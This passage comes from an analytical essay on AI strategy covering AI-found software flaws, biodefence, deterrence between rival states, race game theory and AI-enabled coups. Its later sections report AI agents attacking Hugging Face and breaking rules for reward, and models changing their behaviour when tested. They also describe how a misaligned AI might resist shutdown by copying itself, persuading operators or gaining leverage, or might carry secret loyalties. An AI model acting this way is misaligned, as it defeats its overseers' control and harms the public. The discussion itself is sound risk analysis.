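Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and counted about 23 patches a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if nobody reported another one. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some patches and maintainers may reasonably ignore minor flaws.

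The bottleneck is the people who must check and fix the flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed only one in six of the candidates by November, although 94% of those were real. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, a weekly rate about 30 times that for the open-source reports.

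The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of how few flaws had been patched. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, along with coded records that let outsiders check later disclosures. The security company VulnCheck examined these records and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had evidently found at least some of them, and an attacker could have done the same.

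A patch protects only the people who install it. In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI makes that comparison faster, so users have less time to update.

### How long the head start lasted

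The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill with a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's lead on this test lasted only about a month, until OpenAI, its closest American rival, matched the result with GPT-5.5.

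The time until anyone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards may matter more to defenders. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its result could not predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

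The first sign of catching up came sooner, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot made the model's weights public later. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. It was much less reliable than the best American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5, according to The Decoder.

A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a run cost about $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though neither model finished the attack. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once and cost about $1,000 at $46 each. A real company might notice the failed attempts, but an attacker can spread them across many companies.

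A single serious flaw can be repaired within a lead of four months. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds, and the software industry then usually gives users about 45 days to update before it publishes the details, for a total of about two months. But thousands of flaws are waiting to be patched. Almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, seven out of eight reported open-source flaws still had no known patch, so for most of them *D* was longer than even the upper estimate of the lag.

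### When the attacker gets better

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the earlier Opus 4.6. So software that one model has searched can still contain many flaws that the next model will find.

AISI's newest test is harder. It simulates a well-protected company network with no deliberate way in, and took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a router error gave the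 models an easier start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Still, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, only five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and a defence built to stop Mythos Preview might not have stopped GPT-6 Astra.

Repairing flaws one by one helps little until almost all of them are gone. Suppose a system has 200 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw that remains. If defenders repair 90% of them, 20 remain, and the attacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If they repair 99%, the chance falls to 19%.

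Defenders can do better by removing whole classes of flaws. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's list come from programs that read or write outside the memory they are supposed to use. Programming languages that prevent such errors already exist, and AI could rewrite old code in them. For small, critical programs, it could also help prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. A correct proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, but the attacker can still look for something the specification left out, a fault in the hardware or an employee to deceive. Owners also have to test and install the new programs, and a hospital cannot easily replace a scanner that runs old software.

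### Engineered disease

Deploying a defence can take much longer than designing it, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. In January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, after factories had made doses and researchers had tested them on volunteers. At the end of 2021, only about half the world's people were fully vaccinated. AI could improve the design and perhaps shorten the trials, but people would still have to make the doses and agree to take them.

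An engineered disease could spread too fast for this approach. If cases double every three days, 100 infections become a million in 40 days. The world would need protection already in place, such as stockpiled respirators, better ventilation, and lamps that kill airborne microbes with a type of ultraviolet light thought to be safe for people.

If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, these measures stop an epidemic when they prevent more than

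1 − 1/*R*

of the infections. For a disease with an *R* of 3, that is 67%. For one with an *R* of 12, it is 92%, so measures that easily contain an ordinary disease could fail against one designed to spread. Good filters would still trap airborne particles whatever their genes. But a capable attacker could choose a disease that spreads by touch or through food, or one that attacks crops.

Companies that make DNA to order can also check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous organism. AI could compare every order with known threats in seconds. But an attacker could order from a supplier that refuses to check, and an attacker's AI might design a dangerous sequence that resembles no known threat.

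The 2026 essay that predicted a single military power expresses doubt that voters would accept the more extreme defences. Its author once asked a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligent systems would protect people from biological weapons. The researcher first suggested that people might live for a while in large, comfortable bunkers built by robots, and then suggested injecting everyone with tiny robots that fight disease. The author expects voters to reject both and ask why the government doesn't instead stop a country such as Eritrea from making the weapon.

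This objection is strong against compulsory injections of a technology that no human understands. It is much weaker against clean air, which needs no injection and also prevents ordinary colds and flu. A commenter similarly suggested that ultraviolet light and other protection in the environment would meet less resistance. But if such measures can't stop the worst diseases a superintelligence could design, voters would again have to choose between intrusive protection and preventing others from making those diseases.

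### Physical sites and dangerous AI activity

AI could examine plans of a power grid and find within hours the few sites whose failure would cause the longest blackout. Protecting those sites takes much longer, because companies have to build walls, train guards and buy spare equipment, and a new large transformer can take years to arrive. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California, and the operator needed almost a month to repair it.

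A wall that stops bullets may not stop a swarm of cheap drones. Simple manual controls are more reliable, at least against hackers. When a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, workers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. Even a highly skilled hacker cannot remotely operate a switch that has no connection to a computer, although an attacker with robots or human helpers might reach it.

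The fastest defence against dangerous AI activity is other AI, which can read the records of millions of AI agents as they work. OpenAI uses automated monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. Every developer and data centre would need similar monitors, but nobody can impose them on an open-weight model running on a private computer.

Defences against AI systems have a poor record so far. OpenAI took until 20 July to discover that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July. It believes that the safeguards it used for public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but those safeguards may not work against a more capable system that hides its aims. Banks, telephone companies and DNA suppliers could add their own checks, so that a hidden AI would have to deceive many independent organisations to obtain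 money or materials.

### Can defence replace blocking?

The strongest argument for building defences is that they work even against projects that inspectors have missed. Patched software and clean air protect people whether the attacker is a foreign army, a criminal group or an escaped AI. They also keep working if a treaty collapses. The leader can share them with its rivals, who would then have less reason to fear the leader than if it sabotaged them. Since the leader's AI keeps improving, defenders could always search for weaknesses with a better model than the attackers have.

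Finding weaknesses before attackers do helps only if people install the remedies before the attackers catch up. If installation always takes 12 months and the lead is always six, the world is exposed to each new generation of attacks for six months. A better model would find the weaknesses earlier, but the attackers' models would improve too.

A leader can combine the two approaches. If blocking delays rivals by *B* months, the exposure falls to

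*D* − *L* − *B* months.

In the example, the leader needs to delay its rivals by only six months for each generation, whereas a permanent ban would have to last for decades. Restricted releases already impose a mild form of this delay by withholding a capability while defenders prepare. Installing defences faster also reduces the delay needed. Before superintelligence arrives, a government could pay software maintainers, require companies to install serious patches within days and build clean-air systems into schools and offices.

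Some attacks may have no acceptable remedy. In that case, *D* is effectively infinite, and defence can't replace blocking, no matter how long the block lasts. Even a successful defence can alarm a rival. A working missile shield, for example, would protect the leader's cities but also make it safer for the leader to strike first.

Stronger defences could plausibly replace blocking rivals when the threat is criminals with somewhat better hacking tools, especially if governments speed up repairs. They would be a much weaker replacement against a hostile superintelligence, which would need to find only one gap in software, biology, physical security or human judgement. The leader would probably still have to prevent some dangerous projects, but good defences would let it concentrate on fewer of them and survive some mistakes.

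## How rivals may respond: attack, deterrence or a deal

A leader needs time to block its rivals, make its AI safer or strengthen the world's defences, but its rivals can act before it finishes. A rival that expects to fall behind for good can attack while it still has the strength, threaten to attack, or negotiate a deal that stops anyone from getting far ahead.

### Why a rival might fight early

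War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such a bargain can fail when power is about to shift. The state growing stronger can't credibly promise to hold back later, because nobody will then be able to make it keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

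Suppose two states share something worth 100. If they fought today, the weaker one could expect to end up with 40 after paying for the war, so it would accept a share of 45. Once the stronger state has superintelligence, the weaker one could expect only 5 from a war, and the stronger state could cut its share to about 5. The weaker state therefore does better by fighting now, even though a lasting 45 would be better for both. It waits only if

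what it gets before the shift + what it expects afterwards ≥ what it could get by fighting now.

The leader can try to raise the first term by making concessions early. But if the shift is only months away, their benefits have little time to add up, and the leader could later take back anything it handed over, including territory.

States in this position don't always attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. But a few Chinese bombs could not disarm the United States, so waiting was much less dangerous for it than it might be for a state that expects a rival to be the only one with superintelligence.

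Katzke and Futerman examine three conditions under which an American superintelligence project might avoid a serious risk of war. The first is that China and Russia don't understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no race to win. The second is that the project stays secret, but its data centres, power use and staff would be hard to hide. The third is that China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself, but then the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

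They also explain why a nuclear-armed rival might attack a nuclear-armed leader. The rival could limit its attack to data centres and chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons, and hope that the leader would not risk its own cities by retaliating. In one war game they cite, states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

A leader that only wants time for safety work may look just as threatening. Suppose a company stops making its AI more capable and puts it to work on alignment. Satellite images show its data centre using as much electricity as before. The company also tightens its security, because a rival that stole the model could ignore the pause. From outside, this looks like a secret project in its final stage. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which rivals can keep pace with the project if their spies can get into it, but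 have more reason to use force if the spies can't.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with a former chief executive of Google and a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They think the fear of attack could prevent a bid for dominance, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If a state tried to become the only one with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and expecting this would deter every state from trying. Rivals would have reason to act even if they thought the project would fail, since a system that escaped its owner's control would endanger them too.

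The paper lists the possible attacks from mildest to most severe. In the mildest, spies read a developer's messages. At the next level, hackers or coerced insiders secretly sabotage a training run, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. The next levels are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missiles, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, missiles would probably be unnecessary.

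A leader could try to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to build underground data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend putting large data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that only serves customers.

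Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections.

### Can the threat work?

For MAIM to work, rivals have to notice a bid in time, be able to stop it, and contain the conflict that follows.

Rivals can easily see a new data centre, but an intelligence explosion could begin in an existing one. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. Suppose real bids for dominance occur in 5% of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of them but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. A state that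 attacked after every alarm would then hit a real bid only about a third of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to address this problem. They suggest that an AI system could examine the code in a data centre and report only whether the code broke the rules, without revealing secrets. They admit that this is speculative, and both sides would first have to trust the AI inspector. A state that lets its rivals inspect its data centres has already accepted a large part of a deal.

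Stopping the bid may be just as hard. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues relies mainly on cyberattacks instead. But a leader whose AI is the best at finding software flaws can also use it to fix its own software, so the threat may weaken just as the project becomes more dangerous. If sabotage stops working past some point, the threat also gives the leader a reason to reach that point sooner and in secret.

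Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer that blames a failed run on bad luck learns nothing about what its rivals are willing to do, so the sabotage is unlikely to discourage it from trying again. Open attacks show more clearly what rivals are willing to do, but they are more likely to start a war because they put more pressure on the victim to retaliate.

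To keep a conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance which actions would bring which response. They also note that MAIM would exist alongside nuclear deterrence, which would still give both sides a strong reason to avoid all-out war. Mazarr replies that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so that neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, he argues, each side has to be ready to strike first on uncertain evidence, which he and two colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

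Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, keep investing in AI so that neither fell far behind, and spread out and protect their data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If he is right, rivals have little reason to attack early. If progress is sudden, his plan faces the commitment problem, because a promise of restraint is unreliable once one side no longer needs to keep it. He accepts that leaders who merely expect a sudden shift could be tempted to attack, though he sees no sign that either government thinks this way now.

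MAIM looks most useful against a project that takes years to build in a few enormous data centres. It looks much weaker against a fast improvement in software, which is also when a lead of a few months matters most.

### Racing or pausing

Whether states need threats depends on what they would gain by racing. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which a state would rather pause if it believed its rival would pause too. They illustrate this with the following payoffs for one state, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

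| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Each side does better by matching its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 10 and racing 2, while if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and pausing 0. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both pause or both race. Racing alone is worth only 2 because it may lead to war, loss of control or a dictatorship at home.

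Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is the better choice when

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
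|---|---|
| None | More than 11% |
| A joint pause is worth 3 instead of 10 | More than 50% |
| Pausing alone brings −20 instead of 0 | More than 72% |
| Racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2 | No confidence is enough |

The last change turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the winner would control superintelligence and use it well sees the game roughly this way. The third row describes a state that thinks racing alone is bad but fears conquest even more. Such a state would join a pause only with good inspections.

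A darker article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more, so both race even if catastrophe is likely. Fear of losing alone doesn't make racing rational, though. Suppose a state that races has a 50% chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins, while a state that holds back certainly loses. Racing is then rational only if losing is more than half as bad as catastrophe, with both measured relative to winning. If the racing state might also lose, losing has to be even worse to justify racing.

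Beliefs about the rival can matter more than the danger itself. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections lowered that estimate from 20% to 5%, it would stop, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

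Inspections can threaten a state's security, because inspectors may see more than they need to. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard this as the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be large and mostly separate from civilian AI. They advise states to keep their training data centres apart from the computers that run military AI. This separation may be difficult, since companies already sell the same models they use in their own AI research.

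### How a lead changes the game

The two states are equal in the table of payoffs, so it can't show the effect of a lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a lead in its model. A state that races and gets superintelligence first has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses works as safely as possible, but more slowly. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −*C*.

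Take two equally capable states. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the racer's chance of being first rises to about 82%. Racing alone is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 1.6. When both race, a state that switches to pausing would probably lose, so it switches only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values, either outcome is stable.

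The next table repeats the calculation for a leader with an 88% chance of being first if both sides make the same choice. It uses Roussel and colleagues' names for their four strategic worlds.

| World | What the states do | Values of *C*, equal states | Values of *C*, clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
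| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion is the danger for a leader that wants to use its lead for safety. The leader has time to pause, but pausing gives the laggard a chance to overtake it, as DeepCent tries to do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A joint pause also requires a *C* of 3.6, compared with 1.6 between equal states, because the laggard is more tempted to race. But above 3.6 a joint pause is the only stable outcome, whereas equal states could still both end up racing until *C* reached 8.9.

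A less decisive victory makes cooperation easier. If the winner's advantage is half as large, equal states can sustain a pause once *C* exceeds about 0.3 instead of 1.6. A leader could reduce the winner's advantage by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence, though it would again have to make the promise credible.

Unlike a ban, a pause in this model still lets one state get superintelligence first, only more slowly and without risk, so a laggard that pauses may end up with nothing. The model has just one round and gives no state the option of attacking. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes opinion polls, expert statements and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the political trend is less clear than they suggest.

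### When the laggard gambles

A laggard repeatedly chooses between deploying what it has and waiting until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice. Each state's knowledge grows randomly from one period to the next. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy its most capable version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Winning has a payoff of 0, losing has a payoff of −*e*, and a disaster has a payoff of −1 for both states. The value *e* measures the enmity between the states and is below 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

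A simpler, one-time version shows what drives the laggard. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys an unsafe system, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses anyway. It gambles when

*e* > *d* ÷ (*w* + *d*).

With a 20% risk of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the laggard gambles if losing is more than 40% as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is only 5%, that threshold rises to 80%.

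The full model gives a similar result. A laggard waits if it is far behind or not very hostile, but cuts corners on safety if it is close behind and very hostile. In the second case, the danger to everyone can fall if the laggard catches up, so a small lead over a bitter enemy may be the most dangerous kind. Blocking might help if it leaves the laggard with almost no chance, but a weak block makes the laggard more hostile and still lets it gamble.

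Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the total risk. In one of their low-enmity examples, neither state deploys its most capable version while one is behind if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research reduces that chance to below about 17%, both states always deploy their most capable versions, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further improvements then make the race safer again. So a leader that shares safety methods with a rival has to consider whether they are good enough to offset the rival's greater willingness to deploy.

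### Plan A

Plan A of *AI 2040* is meant to prevent a period in which one power dominates. The United States and China slow AI development together and keep their capabilities close, so neither expects a sudden loss of power that might justify an attack.

Astral Codex Ten describes how a deal between the two governments would work. They would first make chip companies sell only to licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could check on the other. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling AI, but only up to a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time.

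In the mid-2030s, the limit would stop rising when AI reached about the level of the best human experts. The AI systems would then spend years on alignment research inside guarded data centres, with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. People and other AI systems would watch these systems, so the researchers would not have to trust them completely.

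Developers would have to publish their research methods, so no company could keep a private store of ideas, and several companies in both countries would stay near the frontier. Each country could also destroy the other's added chips if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project replaces MAIM's secret sabotage with a threat that both sides have agreed to and can inspect.

Having similar AI systems would not be enough to keep the United States and China equal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would grow about ninefold in ten years. In the scenario, both countries therefore limit the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that each can monitor, so a deal about AI would gradually expand to cover much of the economy.

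### Who decides, and who enforces?

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A covers in detail how to monitor and destroy computing power but includes almost nothing on how to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The essay argues that an agreement should replace such bargaining with rules, but expresses doubt that the United States and China could agree on them, since neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

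One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks even loose bargaining between countries that can see each other's research is better than the present situation. He may be right about how the deal would work once it existed, but a government might refuse to sign if it didn't know how it could lose a dispute and still keep its data centres.

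The threat to destroy computing power has two problems. A government can detect incoming missiles by radar, but it has to rely on experts who disagree to judge whether a new AI method is dangerous. A country could also use the threat for other purposes, such as gaining an economic advantage. Suppose the American and Chinese economies are the same size, and destroying the new chips would shrink the American one by 40% and the Chinese one by 20%. China's economy would end up a third larger than America's, so China might benefit from destroying both countries' chips. The United States would have to consider this before signing a deal.

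The essay also argues that China probably would not want the deal. China leads the United States in many industries, including batteries and industrial robots, and may not believe that being a few months behind in AI threatens it. The author from the AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both sides must want a deal at the same time, which is most likely when neither is sure who will win. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be more stable when it is unclear who is ahead.

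Under Plan A, governments could tap the connections inside data centres and read what people ask AI systems and how the systems reply. Only the equivalent of up to 100,000 H100 chips would come with a guarantee that nobody stores the data, while the equivalent of up to 100 billion could run without one. The AI Futures Project replies that surveillance could be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. It also says the deal would work if much more AI use were private.

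The research published under Plan A is harder to get rid of than the computing power. If the deal collapsed, both countries could destroy chips, but researchers would still know the methods published over ten years. A state that rebuilt its data centres, or had hidden some chips, would start the next race with all of that knowledge.

### The five plans compared

The table compares what a rival would face under each course of action in *AI 2040*. The times for Plans A, B and C are close to Greenblatt's estimates.

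| Plan | AI development | What the rival faces | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Stops | The same ban | As long as the ban lasts |
| A | Slows under joint limits | The same limits, with inspections of both sides | About ten years |
| B | Slows in the leading country | Sabotage | One to three years |
| C | Pauses briefly in the leading country | A leader that pauses but means to stay ahead | A few months |
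| D | Continues as fast as possible | An open race | Little or none |

Plans C and D do nothing to solve the commitment problem, because the rival still expects to fall behind for good. Plan B gives it even more reason to fight. Plans A and S remove the expected shift in power, but only while they last.

*AI 2040* doesn't rate its better plans as the most likely. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports its estimates as a 3% to 15% chance for Plan A, the deal, and a 25% to 50% chance for Plan D, an uncontrolled race. *AI 2040* itself gives a slightly higher range of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it, perhaps because that range includes similar deals. If the five plans cover every possibility, the reported ranges leave 35% to 72% for Plans S, B and C together. Such wide ranges are judgements, not measurements, but they imply that an uncontrolled race is probably more likely than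 the deal.

A deal could also fail after both sides signed it. One estimate in the debate over Plan A is that there is a 35% to 40% risk of the deal collapsing or becoming much less effective within five years. If the risk stayed the same, the deal would have only about a 40% chance of remaining effective for ten years. This affects the choice between Plans A and S. If an agreement collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced three years of safety research by increasingly capable AI. Plan S would have produced much less research, but it would leave the countries with weaker AI, and perhaps fewer chips, when they began to race again.

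## Whether the leader can be trusted, and where it should stop

Every plan for using a lead assumes that the AI does what its owner wants. If the AI is badly aligned, it holds the advantage, even if its owner appears to hold it. Most plans also assume that the owner answers to someone, such as voters or courts. Without that accountability, a few executives or officials can use the AI against their own country's institutions.

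### When the AI itself holds the lead

Scholars of international relations call the present order anarchy because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn this into a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence outside human control might put itself at the top. Even if it were not hostile, it could harm people by pursuing an unintended goal with resources they need.

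Almost any aim would give such a system a reason to stop its owner from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might copy itself across the internet, persuade its operators, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It could also send its code to a foreign government with little to lose and promise to help that government dominate the world. The leader could then lose both control of its AI and its lead over rivals.

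The leader and its AI would face something like the commitment problem between rival states. If people distrusted the system, they would want to shut it down before it became stronger. A system that expected this would have a reason to act first, even if both sides would have preferred to cooperate.

Blocking rivals makes misalignment more dangerous. A leader that disables every other advanced AI also removes the systems that might have detected or resisted its own AI if it were misaligned. To enforce the block, the leader may have to give its AI access to weapons and to other countries' communications, the same access a misaligned AI would need to take power.

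The incidents of 2026 show that developers do not reliably control even their current systems. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations into the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits either.

OpenAI could still stop the system in both cases, and it found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public release. But visible failures are little help in judging how often a system hides its aims. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

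Researchers disagree widely about the size of the danger. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo says that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. Their claim is weaker than Kokotajlo's, because an AI may seek power and fail to get it.

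### How insiders could seize power

Kokotajlo points out that a president can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, because threatening to bomb American cities would not win an election. But superintelligence would also be useful in domestic politics. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

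Their main reason is that even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers hesitated, and within about three hours lawmakers had met inside the building and voted to end martial law. An automated force would have carried out its orders without hesitating, unless someone had designed it to refuse.

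Replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI is one way to remove this protection. Someone could also train an AI to be secretly loyal to one person. It would pass ordinary tests and serve the army or the civil service normally until that person ordered it to act. A third danger is that only a few officials may have access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion and hacking, leaving the legislators and judges who are supposed to restrain them without comparable help.

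*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways this could happen, which would take very different amounts of time. A private group could build its own AI-controlled armed force, but it would need factories and would probably not finish within a lead of a few months. A military coup could take hours if the armed forces had already given AI control of their weapons. Elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances, for example by replacing officials who object and finding legal pretexts for each step. This might take years, but much of it would look lawful at first.

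The third route could also continue after the international lead has ended. A Chinese superintelligence would do little to help Congress restrain an American president. This route depends instead on how long the insiders have better AI than everyone at home who might stop them.

### Checks that have to work within months

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

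Ordinary oversight is slow. In the Watergate scandal, more than two years passed between the burglary in June 1972 and President Nixon's resignation in August 1974, although the press, the courts and Congress all did their work. A six-month lead would have ended long before then. The checks would therefore have to be in place before anyone had superintelligence.

Sharing access could work fastest, because a developer could let a congressional committee or a court use its best system within days. Their staff could then use it to examine the executive's orders. But each new user adds to the risk of a leak, so a leader that is also trying to keep its AI from China has a plausible excuse for refusing.

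Buying from several suppliers fails when the government needs it most, because only one company may have superintelligence during the lead. The government could still use the next-best systems to review the leader's work, though they might miss a well-hidden fault. Any search for secret loyalties must happen before the AI helps to train its successor, because an AI with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into the new system.

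The AI Futures Project recommends limiting the gap between the AI that a company's staff use and the AI available to the public. This would protect people against insiders, but it conflicts with restricted releases, which widen the gap to give defenders time to prepare. A compromise would be to restrict dangerous capabilities such as hacking while giving legislators, courts and journalists the leader's best AI help with law and analysis.

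A developer could also train its AI to refuse to take part in a coup, but this is a weak check on the people who control the training, because they can remove the refusal. *All Watched Over* (2026) supports such guardrails but argues that a model's personality can never replace the democratic process. The United States, it says, has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. *Liberty by Design* likewise advises designing institutions for the day when voters elect a would-be tyrant, and warns against automating the military and the executive branch without strengthening the checks on them.

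An attempted coup could also let the AI itself take power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. So even an ambitious official who cares nothing for democracy has a selfish reason to fear badly aligned AI.

### How much alignment each task needs

The leader can use its AI for some tasks without trusting it much. The table compares four of these tasks, starting with the one that needs the least trust.

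| Task | What the AI needs access to | How people can check it | What a badly aligned AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Data and computers | Repeat the experiment or test the product | Waste time, hide flaws in its results |
| Weapons design | Military secrets, test results | Test prototypes | Leave itself a way to control the weapons |
| Worldwide monitoring | Data from every country, perhaps armed force | Compare its reports with inspections | Conceal a secret project, accuse an innocent state |
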